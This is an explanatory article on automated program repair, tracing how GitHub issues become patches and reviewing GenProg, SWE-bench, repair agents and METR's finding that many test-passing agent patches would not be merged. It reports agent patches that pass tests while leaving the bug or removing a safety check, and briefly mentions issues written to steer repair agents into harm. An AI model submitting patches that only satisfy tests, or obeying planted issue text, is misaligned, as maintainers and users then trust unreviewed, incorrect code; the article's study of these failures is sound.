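# Program repair agents that turn GitHub issues into patches, and how far their output is trusted

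## How a bug report becomes a merged patch

Automated program repair uses software to fix faults in other software. The field is older than language models, but its usual tool today is the repair agent, a language model that can read, edit and run code. The agent starts from a written bug report and produces a patch, which is a set of changes to a program's code. Much of this work happens on GitHub, a website where programmers store code, report faults and comment on each other's changes. People read some patches carefully before they enter a program, glance at others, and leave some unread.

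### From issue to release

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) discusses a short program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Given 0 and 55, it prints the correct answer, 55, but then never stops, because it works by repeated subtraction and subtracting 0 leaves 55 unchanged. Suppose this program is a public project on GitHub and a user runs into the fault.

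A user opens an issue, which is a bug report or request on the project's GitHub page. According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, anyone who can read a project can do this unless its administrators have switched issues off. On most public projects, that means anyone with an account. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) reported that projects can now also restrict who may open an issue, which may help those that receive too many low-quality reports. At this step, the project has only the reporter's account of what went wrong. The reporter may be mistaken, or may have written the issue to make a repair agent do harm.

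The maintainers, who decide what enters the project's code, then triage the report. They decide whether the bug is real, how much it matters and who should deal with it. This is a lot of work on a popular project. In the mid-2000s, a Mozilla developer complained of almost 300 new bugs a day, "far too much for only the Mozilla programmers to handle". A maintainer who doesn't reproduce the bug passes on the reporter's account unchecked.

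A maintainer can then write the patch or hand the issue to an agent. The divisor program needs only one added line, which stops it after it prints the answer. In *Managing OSS with AI*, Powell (2025) described, as a maintainer, writing up a task, assigning it to GitHub's Copilot coding agent and reviewing the result. Powell sometimes sent the agent comments so it could revise its work, but more often copied the work to a local machine and finished it by hand, especially during an upgrade to a version of the Aspire framework that the models had no information about.

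The finished patch goes to the project as a pull request, a request for the maintainers to merge it (accept it into the main code). An outsider can open one without permission to change the original project. They usually make a personal copy of the project (a fork), change the copy and propose those changes to the original, as described in the GitHub forum thread *What access permission is needed to create a Pull Request*.

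The pull request normally triggers continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the project and runs its tests. Many of these are regression tests, which developers rerun after a change to check that what worked before still works. For the divisor program, one might check that 1071 and 1029 still give 21. *Repairnator patches programs automatically* (Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, 2019) reports that about one build in four fails, most often because of failing tests. A pass means that the patch satisfied those tests. The project is trusting that the tests cover the behaviour its users depend on, although developers usually wrote them with other changes in mind.

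A reviewer, typically a maintainer, reads the patch and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. Some projects add an AI reviewer, a language model that comments on pull requests and, where the project allows it, approves them. Whether a merge has to wait for any of this depends on the project's settings. The main one is required approval, a rule that blocks a merge until a set number of reviewers have approved. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes several refinements:

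- approval must come from the code owner, the person responsible for the files in question;
- an approval lapses if the patch changes afterwards, which stops a contributor from slipping unread code into an approved pull request;
- somebody other than the person who made the latest change must approve it;
- chosen CI checks must pass before the merge.

All of these are optional, and by default they do not apply to administrators. The last can also be met without running the check, because GitHub counts a skipped check as a pass. Anyone with write access (the right to change the project's code) can also set a check's result, unless the project has named the one app whose result it will accept.

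Microsoft's .NET project shows what human review can add. Toub (2026) reported in *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* that Microsoft's engineers handled 878 pull requests from Copilot's agent in that repository over ten months and merged 535 of them, about 61%. Toub maintained that the team was still responsible for everything it shipped and had not lowered its standards. The trade publication LeadDev described one agent pull request for .NET that the team closed without merging. The agent had blocked the symptom at one point in the code and then added tests for the block, without tracing the cause. Such tests can pass while the bug still occurs through another path in the code.

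After approval, a maintainer merges the patch, or GitHub merges it automatically if the project has enabled this. Users get it with the next release. Few of them will read the code, so they rely on the project to have done the earlier steps properly, and they usually can't tell which ones it skipped.

### Repair by search

GenProg, the best-known repair tool before language models, took its entire specification from tests and did not use the issue's text. Weimer and colleagues gave it a faulty program, at least one test that failed because of the bug, and a set of passing tests that represented everything the program was supposed to keep doing.

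GenProg then generated variants of the program. It concentrated its changes on statements that ran during the failing test, and mostly left alone those that also ran during passing tests. It could delete a statement, swap two, or insert a copy of one from elsewhere in the program. It could not write new statements, on the theory that a program that is missing a check in one place probably performs it correctly in another. It scored each variant by the tests it passed and built the next generation from the high scorers. The search ended when a variant passed every test, and a clean-up step then removed changes that made no difference. The method repaired ten C programs, totaling 63,000 lines, in under 200 seconds on average.

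A patch can pass the failing test and still be wrong. One possible "repair" of the divisor program deletes the whole calculation, prints the second number and quits. Given 0 and 55, it prints 55 and stops, so the failing test now passes. Given 1071 and 1029, it prints 1029, but the correct answer is 21. A single regression test is enough to expose the error, but only if somebody has written it.

In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues ran an improved version of GenProg on 105 defects from eight open-source programs, including PHP, Python and the network analyser Wireshark. They found the defects by searching each project's history for points where developers had made a failing test pass. By their count, GenProg repaired 55 of the 105, at an average of $7.32 in rented computing time per repair.

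### The 2015 studies

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches, along with patches from two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They called a patch plausible if it produced correct outputs for every input in the test suite, and correct if it actually removed the defect. They also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. The counts below are of defects.

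| Tool | Defects tried | Fixes first reported | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

The first drop, from 55 to 18 for GenProg, came from faults in the experiment. Some test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error and ignored its output. The second drop matters more for later work, because those patches passed properly run tests and were still wrong. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. A patch that removes a feature can still pass if no test exercises that feature. Some deletions removed safety checks and introduced new vulnerabilities.

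Long and Rinard, two of the four researchers behind the study, were also developing competing repair tools, so they had an interest in the result. But the study included a test exposing the fault in each incorrect patch, and anyone could run these tests. When the researchers added them to the test suites and reran GenProg on the cases it had got wrong, it found no patches. Better tests blocked the incorrect patches but did not lead to correct ones, at least for a tool that could make so few kinds of changes.

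In an earlier experiment, researchers had asked developers to work with some of GenProg's patches and concluded that the patches were as maintainable as human ones. Qi and colleagues found no sign that any participant had noticed the patches were wrong, though the participants had answered questions about maintenance and had not been asked to judge correctness.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured the same weakness under controlled conditions. The study used 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a beginners' course in C, each with two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment, and the researchers generated most of the other automatically from a model solution. They gave the repair tools only the instructor's suite and graded the patches on the other. The median GenProg patch passed all of the tests it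 was built on and 75% of the others. This is called overfitting, where a patch fits the tests it was made to pass but fails to generalise to the behaviour those tests stand for.

Thinner test suites made the overfitting worse. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break something in it than to fix it. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs against the same tests, and the tools did no worse. The programs were written by novices and were only about 13 to 24 lines long, so the 75% figure can't be assumed to hold for professional software. Still, together with Qi and colleagues' results on large programs, the study makes it hard to blame the overfitting on one tool or one badly built benchmark.

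At first, researchers seldom measured correctness and instead counted patches that passed the tests, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020). Later they turned to two other methods, described in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018): a tool's developers either inspected its patches by hand or ran a second, independently generated test suite. Manual inspection may be biased because the developers are judging their own tool, and a second test suite can still miss incorrect patches.

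### A person between patch and merge

Two projects in the late 2010s tried program repair outside the laboratory, and both required a human decision before a patch was merged. Repairnator, a bot that French and Swedish researchers ran from 2017, watched CI builds of open-source Java projects and tried to repair failures before the developers could. *How to Design a Program Repair Bot?* (Urli and Seinturier, 2018) reports 11,523 test failures in 1,609 projects and patches for only 15 bugs. In its last phase, in the first half of 2018, the bot produced 102 patches. A team member reviewed the candidates and passed on only those that resembled a human fix, without odd or convoluted code. The team sent twelve to the projects' developers, who merged five.

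Repairnator first had a patch merged on 12 January 2018. A build failed at about 12:30, Repairnator produced a patch at 1:18, a member of its team approved it at 1:35, and the developer merged it at 2:10 with the comment "Weird, I thought I already fixed this". The developer reviewed the patch believing that it came from Luc Esape, a junior engineer with a profile picture. The researchers had invented Esape because earlier work suggested that people accept contributions less readily from bots than from humans. The merge is evidence that one person who knew the code found the patch acceptable, but it doesn't prove that the patch was correct.

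Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* (September 2018) describes SapFix, a tool the company used internally to fix crashes in its Android app. An automated testing tool found the crashes, and a static analysis tool, which inspects code for known kinds of fault without running it, helped locate the cause. SapFix then undid the change that had introduced the crash, applied a template drawn from past human fixes, or tried small alterations to the faulty statement. It checked whether each candidate compiled, whether the crash persisted and whether new crashes appeared. Candidates that passed went to an engineer, who had to approve a fix before it could go into the product. Because the automatic checks mostly concerned crashes, much of the judgment about whether the app still worked as intended depended on the reviewer and any existing tests.

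GenProg needed a failing test, Repairnator a failed build and SapFix a crash. A language-model agent can start from the issue alone, so text written by a stranger now helps determine what the patch does. Passing the tests still doesn't show that a patch is correct or safe. Whether a patch fixes the bug, whether it is safe, and whether someone entitled to approve it has reviewed it are separate questions. Some of the patches that Qi and colleagues examined passed every test but added a vulnerability. The one-line repair to the divisor program would be correct and harmless even if an administrator merged it unread. A maintainer with full authority can also read a patch carefully, approve it, and be wrong about what it does.

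## SWE-agent on SWE-bench: from issue text to a graded patch

SWE-bench is a benchmark of 2,294 repair tasks from real GitHub projects. In each task, a language model receives an issue and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a patch, and a script grades it by running tests withheld from the model, without anyone reading the patch. SWE-agent, an early agent for these tasks, appeared in 2024, and its developers published enough about its runs for readers to follow them step by step.

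### Building the tasks

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 93,000 pull requests for *SWE-bench* from twelve popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. They kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's test files, which suggested that the contributor had written a test for the fix. That left 11,407 candidates.

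For each candidate, they then installed the old version of the project, added the new tests and ran them twice, first without the rest of the pull request and then with it. They kept a candidate only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. They also dropped tasks whose tests used a function or class that the human fix had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. Only 2,294 tasks remained, and many of the others were dropped because the old software would no longer install or run.

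A script split each surviving pull request into two patches. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path became the test patch, which the model never receives. The remaining changes became the reference solution, or "gold patch". The model gets the issue's title and body. The dataset keeps early comments in a separate field, which the 2023 experiments did not use.

The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The human fix changes about 33 lines on average, so most of the work is finding the right place to edit.

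Every SWE-bench task comes from a merged fix, so maintainers had already agreed that the issue described something worth changing. An agent working on newly opened issues can't assume this. SWE-bench contains almost no mistaken reports, so it can't be used to tell whether an agent would recognise one.

### The pass condition

For each task the dataset lists two groups of tests. FAIL_TO_PASS holds the tests that failed on the old code and passed after the human fix. PASS_TO_PASS holds those that passed both times. A patch resolves the task only if:

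- it applies to the old code;
- every FAIL_TO_PASS test now passes;
- every PASS_TO_PASS test still passes.

The grading script resets the project to its old state, installs it, and applies the test patch and then the model's patch. If the model's patch doesn't apply, the script tries to fix its formatting and retries. It then runs the tests and compares the results with the two lists, counting any missing test as a failure. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves, with no partial credit within a task.

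The PASS_TO_PASS tests guard against patches that delete a feature, as GenProg's often did. In the median task, 51 tests check that existing behaviour still works. But the script runs only the test files that the human contributor changed, so damage elsewhere in the project can go unnoticed. A patch that meets the pass condition is a plausible patch, but later reviewers found that some of these patches were wrong.

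GenProg used the same tests to search for a patch and to grade it. A SWE-bench agent can't use the grading tests in its search, so the benchmark is closer to the experiment by Smith and colleagues, who graded patches on a second set of tests. The agent can run the project's existing tests, but these normally pass already because nobody had yet written one for the bug.

The model could find the human fix online, or in the project's later history if its copy includes that. The set-up described in *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore cuts off network access and deletes all history after the issue. It also tells the model not to change the tests. Otherwise the model might, for example, rename a function throughout the project, including in the tests, and then fail when the grader restores the original tests, which use the old name.

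### One task: astropy-12907

The task astropy-12907 comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Astropy's users build models, which are functions that turn input numbers into output numbers, and can join them with the symbol `&` into a compound model that runs them side by side on separate inputs. A model is separable if each output depends only on its own input. In the examples in Astropy's documentation, two shifts placed side by side are separable, but a rotation is not, because it mixes its two inputs. The function `separability_matrix` returns a table with a row for each output and a column for each input, marked true where the output depends on the input.

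In 2022 a user reported that the table was wrong when one compound model sat inside another. The user had joined a map projection, which mixes its two inputs, to two straight-line functions, which have one input each. When the user listed all three in a row, the table was correct. When the user first joined the two lines into a pair, and then joined the projection to the pair, the table showed each line depending on both of the lines' inputs. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the two tables were:

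```
Expected        Returned
1 1 0 0         1 1 0 0
1 1 0 0         1 1 0 0
0 0 1 0         0 0 1 1
0 0 0 1         0 0 1 1
```

The issue included short code snippets for the working and failing cases, with their output. The user didn't identify a cause and said they might be missing something.

The fault was in `_cstack`, the function that handles `&` in Astropy's source code. It builds the large table from two smaller ones, putting the left-hand model's table in the top left corner and the right-hand model's in the bottom right. It copied the left-hand table correctly. For the right-hand one, it filled the whole corner with ones:

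```
cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = 1
```

The human fix copied the table that the program had already computed:

```
cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = right
```

The mistake was easy to miss because it affects the result only when the right-hand table should contain a zero, as it should for a pair of independent lines. Python groups a chain such as `a & b & c` from the left, so the item on the right is usually a single model. If that model is a straight line, its table has one cell, and the correct value is 1 anyway.

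The contributor who fixed the bug added four combinations to an existing test. Two had a compound model nested on the right, failed on the old code, and make up the FAIL_TO_PASS list. The other two, a flat chain and a group nested on the left, already passed, so they went into PASS_TO_PASS with the older tests from the same file. The new tests use rotations, shifts and scalings instead of the reporter's projection and lines, so a patch that handled only the reporter's exact models would fail. A patch could still pass if it corrected the right-hand table in a different way from the contributor's fix.

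### SWE-agent's loop

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models needed their own software tools, much as programmers use specialised editors. The models of the time struggled in an ordinary shell, a text window for typing commands. They had no simple way to change a few lines of a long file, and the shell often printed nothing after an edit to show whether it had worked. SWE-agent adds a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing, which its developers called an agent-computer interface.

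In each turn, the agent's model writes a short note on what it intends to do, followed by one command. The system runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before choosing the next command. To save space, the system keeps only the last five outputs in full and reduces each earlier one to a single line.

The model first reads the issue and some general instructions. In the successful runs that Yang and colleagues analysed, it then either tried to reproduce the bug or searched for the faulty code. To reproduce a bug, it creates a file, writes a short program that should trigger the bug, and runs it. On the Astropy task, this program could be the reporter's code with little change, and it would print the wrong table.

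To find the code, the model searches for words from the issue. The reporter included the line that imports `separability_matrix` from `astropy.modeling.separable`, so a search would quickly lead to the right file. SWE-agent shows at most 50 search results and prompts the model to narrow its search if there are more. It displays a file 100 lines at a time, with line numbers. The model would still have to follow the calls from `separability_matrix` down to `_cstack`, which does not appear in the issue.

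To edit a file, the model gives the first and last lines to replace and the new text. SWE-agent checks the result for basic errors, such as bad indentation, and discards the edit if it fails. If the edit passes, SWE-agent shows the changed code. The model usually then runs its reproduction program again, and if the output is still wrong, it reads more code or tries another edit. From the fifth turn onwards, editing and running Python were the two most common actions.

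When the model submits, the difference between the old and new code becomes the patch. If a run exceeds its $4 budget, the system submits the edits made so far.

Yang and colleagues tested parts of SWE-agent's interface by removing them, using GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler tasks. The full system solved 18.0% of the tasks, and an agent with only a shell solved 11.0%. Removing the editing command lowered the score to 10.3%, and removing the automatic check on edits lowered it to 15.0%. With a search tool that showed results one at a time, the agent solved 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool. The model tended to step through every result, using up its budget.

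Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. Yang and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to sort 248 failed runs by cause, after checking that its labels matched their own 87% of the time on a sample. About half of the failures were patches that did not fix the problem or fixed it too narrowly. Another 23.4% came from a series of failed edits. Better editing tools could help with the failed edits, but a narrow fix may well pass the program the model wrote to reproduce the bug, since that program tests the case in the issue.

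Other agents use a similar loop with more tools. OpenHands, an open platform first called OpenDevin, records every action and result in a single event stream. According to *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), its main agent can also pass part of a job to a specialist agent, such as one that browses the web.

### Agentless, AutoCodeRover and mini-SWE-agent

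Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) questioned whether a model needed to choose its own next step. An agent's run could take 30 or 40 turns, and an early mistake could spoil the turns that followed. Their system, Agentless, always follows the same sequence of steps.

It first gives the model a list of the project's files and has it pick the ones that probably need changing. A separate search compares the issue with pieces of code to find files the model may have missed. The model then gets an outline of the chosen files, without the full code, and picks the relevant classes and functions. Finally, it reads those and picks the lines to edit. In about 82% of the Lite tasks, the files chosen in the first step included all the ones that the human fix had changed. After the last step, the locations chosen in a single attempt covered the human edit in only about half the tasks.

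Agentless makes four attempts at locating the code to change and writes ten patches for each. It also asks the model for up to 40 test programs based on the issue and runs them on the original code. It discards those that do not reproduce the bug and keeps the most common of the rest. Of the 40 patches, it keeps those that break the fewest existing tests, then narrows these to the ones that pass the new test. If several remain, it submits the one the model wrote most often, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.

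Agentless solved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks, or 32%, at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent solved 55 with the same model, GPT-4o, at $2.53. Much of the gain came from how Agentless chose among the 40 patches it generated for each task. It solved 77 tasks when it chose by vote alone. Using the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding tests written from the issue raised it to 96. At least one of the 40 patches was correct by the benchmark's standard in 126 tasks, so in 30 tasks Agentless had a passing patch but submitted a different one.

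*AutoCodeRover* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) leaves the model more freedom and uses the program's syntax tree, which represents code as nested classes, functions and statements. The model can request a class, or a function within it, by name instead of searching files for matching text. Requesting a class returns only an outline, and the model can then request the functions that look relevant. After each round, it decides whether it has enough context. A second agent then writes the patch, with up to three tries at producing one in a valid format.

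This search works because people who report bugs tend to mention names from the code, which Zhang and colleagues call "hints". With one attempt at each Lite task, AutoCodeRover solved 19% at an average cost of $0.43. It solved 22% when the researchers also ran the developers' tests and told it which functions looked most suspect based on the failing tests. An agent working on a new issue would not have those tests, so 19% is the fairer figure.

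The SWE-agent team later built mini-SWE-agent, which drops most of the original interface. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes a loop that asks the model for a command, runs it in the shell and returns the result, until the task is finished. The agent has no special editor or search tool. The SWE-bench website uses it to compare models on equal terms, and the agent's project page reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. In 2024 a similarly bare agent scored 11% on SWE-bench Lite, another subset. The subsets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that newer models can do much of what the SWE-agent interface once did for them.

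### What the agent takes from the issue

The four systems search and test differently, but all start from the same issue text, usually a few paragraphs written by a user. Xia and colleagues read all 300 SWE-bench Lite issues and recorded what kinds of information they contained. The table lists their findings and the step that each kind of information affects.

| Part of the issue | Step it affects | What Xia and colleagues found |
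|---|---|---|
| Names of files, classes or functions | Finding the code | About half the issues identify the file to change, and fewer than 10% the exact lines |
| Error trace, the list of calls that led to a crash | Finding the code | Solve rates were highest when the issue gave the location in words, and next highest when an error trace gave it |
| Code that triggers the bug | Reproducing and rerunning | Agentless did well on these issues, but other systems did worse than their own average |
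| Required behaviour | Editing and deciding when to stop | 10% of issues lack information needed to pass the tests |
| Suggested fix | Editing | 4.3% contain the exact human patch, 9.7% describe all the steps, and 5.0% suggest something misleading |

The result for issues that include code triggering the bug is surprising, since many agents try to reproduce the bug first. Xia and colleagues attribute it to Agentless turning this code into a test for choosing patches. Their explanation is plausible, although issues with code examples may also differ from the others in difficulty.

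The issue's description of the required behaviour matters most for judging the patch. An error trace can lead the agent to the line that crashed, but it doesn't show what should have happened instead. In the Astropy issue, the correct table for the flat chain showed what the nested version should return, and a model could check its patch against that table. Some other issues leave out a detail that the hidden tests require, such as the exact wording of a new error message, so an agent can solve the underlying problem and still fail.

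Unlike GenProg, a SWE-bench agent has to work out the desired behaviour from the issue, so the issue serves as a specification, a statement of what the program should do. The test the agent writes for itself depends on the same text. If the reporter has misunderstood the program, the agent can write a test for the wrong behaviour, change the code to match, and see the test pass.

Agentless shows how unreliable these tests could be. It produced a test that appeared to reproduce the bug in 213 of the 300 tasks, but only 94 of those tests passed when Xia and colleagues applied the human fix. Some issues lacked enough detail for a proper test. The tests still improved the final score, because Agentless used them only to choose among patches that had already done best on the existing tests, and ignored them if no patch passed.

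Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in finished patches. Over three attempts per task, AutoCodeRover produced patches that passed the benchmark's tests for 78 Lite tasks. The researchers compared these patches with the human fixes and judged that 51 of the tasks, about 65%, had a correct one. Most of the wrong patches changed the right function in the wrong way. In some cases the model followed a fix proposed by the reporter, but the developers had chosen a different one. In others it fixed only the case the reporter mentioned, while the developers fixed several related cases. The researchers concluded that an issue, like a set of tests, can be an incomplete specification.

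Researchers disagree about whether fixes suggested in issues make the benchmark too easy. Xia and colleagues removed issues that contained the exact patch, were misleading or lacked information, which left 249 tasks. Most systems kept roughly the same rank. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) objected to another group calling such suggestions "solution leak", because many projects ask reporters to suggest a fix and an agent on GitHub would see them too. This is a convincing defence of the benchmark's realism, but a high score may still partly reflect work the reporters had already done.

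Suggestions also let the reporter directly influence the code. The agents described here have no separate step to check whether a suggestion is sound or honest, and other researchers have since rewritten SWE-bench issues to exploit this.

### SWE-bench Verified and the scores since 2023

In the first SWE-bench tests, in 2023, Jimenez and colleagues gave each model the issue and a selection of files and asked for a patch in one attempt, without letting it run anything. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, and 4.8% when it was given the files that the human fix had changed. SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of the full benchmark in 2024.

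Later that year, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that professional developers checked whether the issues were clear and the tests suitable. Epoch AI reports that 93 developers took part, with three reviewing each task. According to Brand and Denain, this screening removed more than two thirds of the tasks reviewed.

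The remaining tasks are mostly small. The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the project could fix 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours. These estimates may be optimistic. When the evaluation group METR had engineers try four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, although four tasks are too few to be sure.

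Verified is also narrow. All the code is in Python, nearly half the tasks come from Django, and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Each task must have a merged fix with new tests, which favours small, self-contained bugs. The human review also favours issues that are written more clearly than many on GitHub.

By late 2026 the leading models had solved nearly all of the benchmark. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which collects published results, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 96.0%, Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. The testing company Vals AI measured Opus 5 at 97.0% using only a shell. In 2025 Brand and Denain wrote that scores near the top would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium issues in Python projects on their own. The models have now reached that level, at least for issues that maintainers have accepted and reviewers have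 found clear.

The last few percentage points are harder to interpret. Brand and Denain estimated that between 5% and 10% of the Verified tasks were flawed, for instance because the tests required something the issue did not mention. A model that passes 97% must be passing some of those tasks, unless the estimate was too high, which it may have been because they judged the tasks strictly. But the projects and their fixes are public, and the models were probably trained on many of them, which could help a model supply a detail missing from the issue. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

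## Maintainers and auditors check patches that pass the tests

The best language models now pass the tests on nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified. Those tests cover the reported bug and some nearby behaviour, but a maintainer also cares about the rest of the project and how the code is written. In March 2026 METR reported that it had shown test-passing patches to maintainers of the projects, and it estimated that they would decline to merge roughly half. Nobody had planted anything in the issues or the code, so the result shows how far passing tests can be trusted under ordinary conditions.

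### METR's experiment

METR recruited four active maintainers by email, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. These three projects are among the twelve in SWE-bench and account for 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

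The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by agents, most of which had passed SWE-bench's tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, with the code as it stood before the fix, and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written it. The maintainers may sometimes have guessed, because agents have recognisable habits and the human fixes were already in the maintainers' own projects.

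METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. CI could not run on such old code, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also told them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had instructed the agents to write any. This favoured the agents, since maintainers would often send back a patch without tests. For each patch, the maintainers accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had progressed towards being mergeable.

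The maintainers accepted about 68% of the human patches, or roughly 32 of 47, although the projects had already merged all of them. On average, they judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the disagreements were probably about small fixes. METR took this as a sign that the decision to merge is partly subjective. The result also shows that an approval can depend on who reviews the patch and when.

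METR needed to allow for this, because a model shouldn't lose marks for a strictness that human contributors would have met too. It divided each model's merge rate by the human one:

```
adjusted merge rate = merge rate for the model's patches / 0.68
```

If the maintainers accepted patches for 34% of the tasks, the adjusted rate would be 34 / 68, or 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

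On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The average rates in this table follow from METR's two gaps and the 68% baseline.

| Share of tasks, average of five models | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Patch passed the tests | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Patch passed and the maintainers accepted it | 22.7% | 33.4% |
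| Gap in percentage points | 34.9 | 24.2 |

On these figures, the maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. They therefore rejected about 61%, or 42% after the adjustment, and METR's "roughly half" is a round number between the two.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers would reject a good patch from an agent as often as a good patch from a person. It also depends on only 47 human patches, and METR left the uncertainty in that baseline out of its error margins. With a sample that small, the true baseline could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%. Even at 55%, the gap would be around 16 points.

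The size of the gap is less certain. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so METR's data can't show whether the larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers sorted their rejections into three main groups. Some patches had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others solved the issue but broke other code. The most serious did not correctly fix the problem in the issue, even though they passed the tests for it. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR put "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections in this last group.

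These groups affect trust in the tests differently. A patch that passes but leaves the bug in place shows that the tests missed a fault they were meant to detect. A rejection over style, such as an awkward function name, doesn't show a flaw in the tests, because test suites aren't meant to check style.

The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its test-passing patches to be functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had previously failed the tests failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

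METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. This reduced the unadjusted gap from 34.9 points to 23.8, so near misses explain about a third of the original gap. The maintainers thought the other rejected patches needed more work.

METR also expressed the difference in terms of task length, measured by how long a person would need. It estimated the length at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes if it meant satisfying a maintainer. METR trusted the direction of this result more than the numbers, because most SWE-bench tasks are short and the estimates extend beyond the data.

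METR acknowledged several limits of the study. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The maintainers had no CI, and the issues were old. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, which several generations of models have since overtaken. METR thought better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and it did not present the gap as a limit on what the models could do.

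It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and merge rates was closing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was only weakly significant. It shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the study's four researchers, thinks even a tenfold gap would close quickly because capabilities double every three to six months. A repeat of the study with current models could well find a smaller gap, but maintainers would still need to read the patches, because test scores alone did not reveal the original gap.

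### Stronger tests on "solved" issues

Paying maintainers to review patches is expensive, and two research teams in 2025 looked for wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified by running more tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 plausible patches from the agents CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands.

They first ran the project tests that SWE-bench leaves out, which are in files the human contributor had not changed. Between 7.2% and 8.4% of each agent's patches failed at least one test that the human fix passed. In one task, the agent had to make Django save session data in an older format. Its patch passed the benchmark's tests, but a test elsewhere in the project showed that Django's existing function for reading the older format could not read the saved data. Counting such patches as failures lowered the agents' scores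 by 4.5 points on average.

The researchers then built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for inputs on which two patches behave differently. It runs the project's tests to find functions that lead to the changed code. For up to ten of these functions, it gives a language model the agent's patch and the human one and has it write tests that should pass with one and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times under each patch and discards any whose results vary between runs. It found that 29.6% of the plausible patches behaved differently from the human ones.

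One of these came from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation off crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", though neither coordinate was imaginary. With evaluation off, SymPy left the imaginary part of each number as an unsimplified expression, and the check treated any number with such an expression as imaginary. The human fix changed the check to test whether the imaginary part was nonzero. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The crash stopped and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept a point with an imaginary coordinate in that mode. GenProg had removed safety checks in much the same way a decade earlier.

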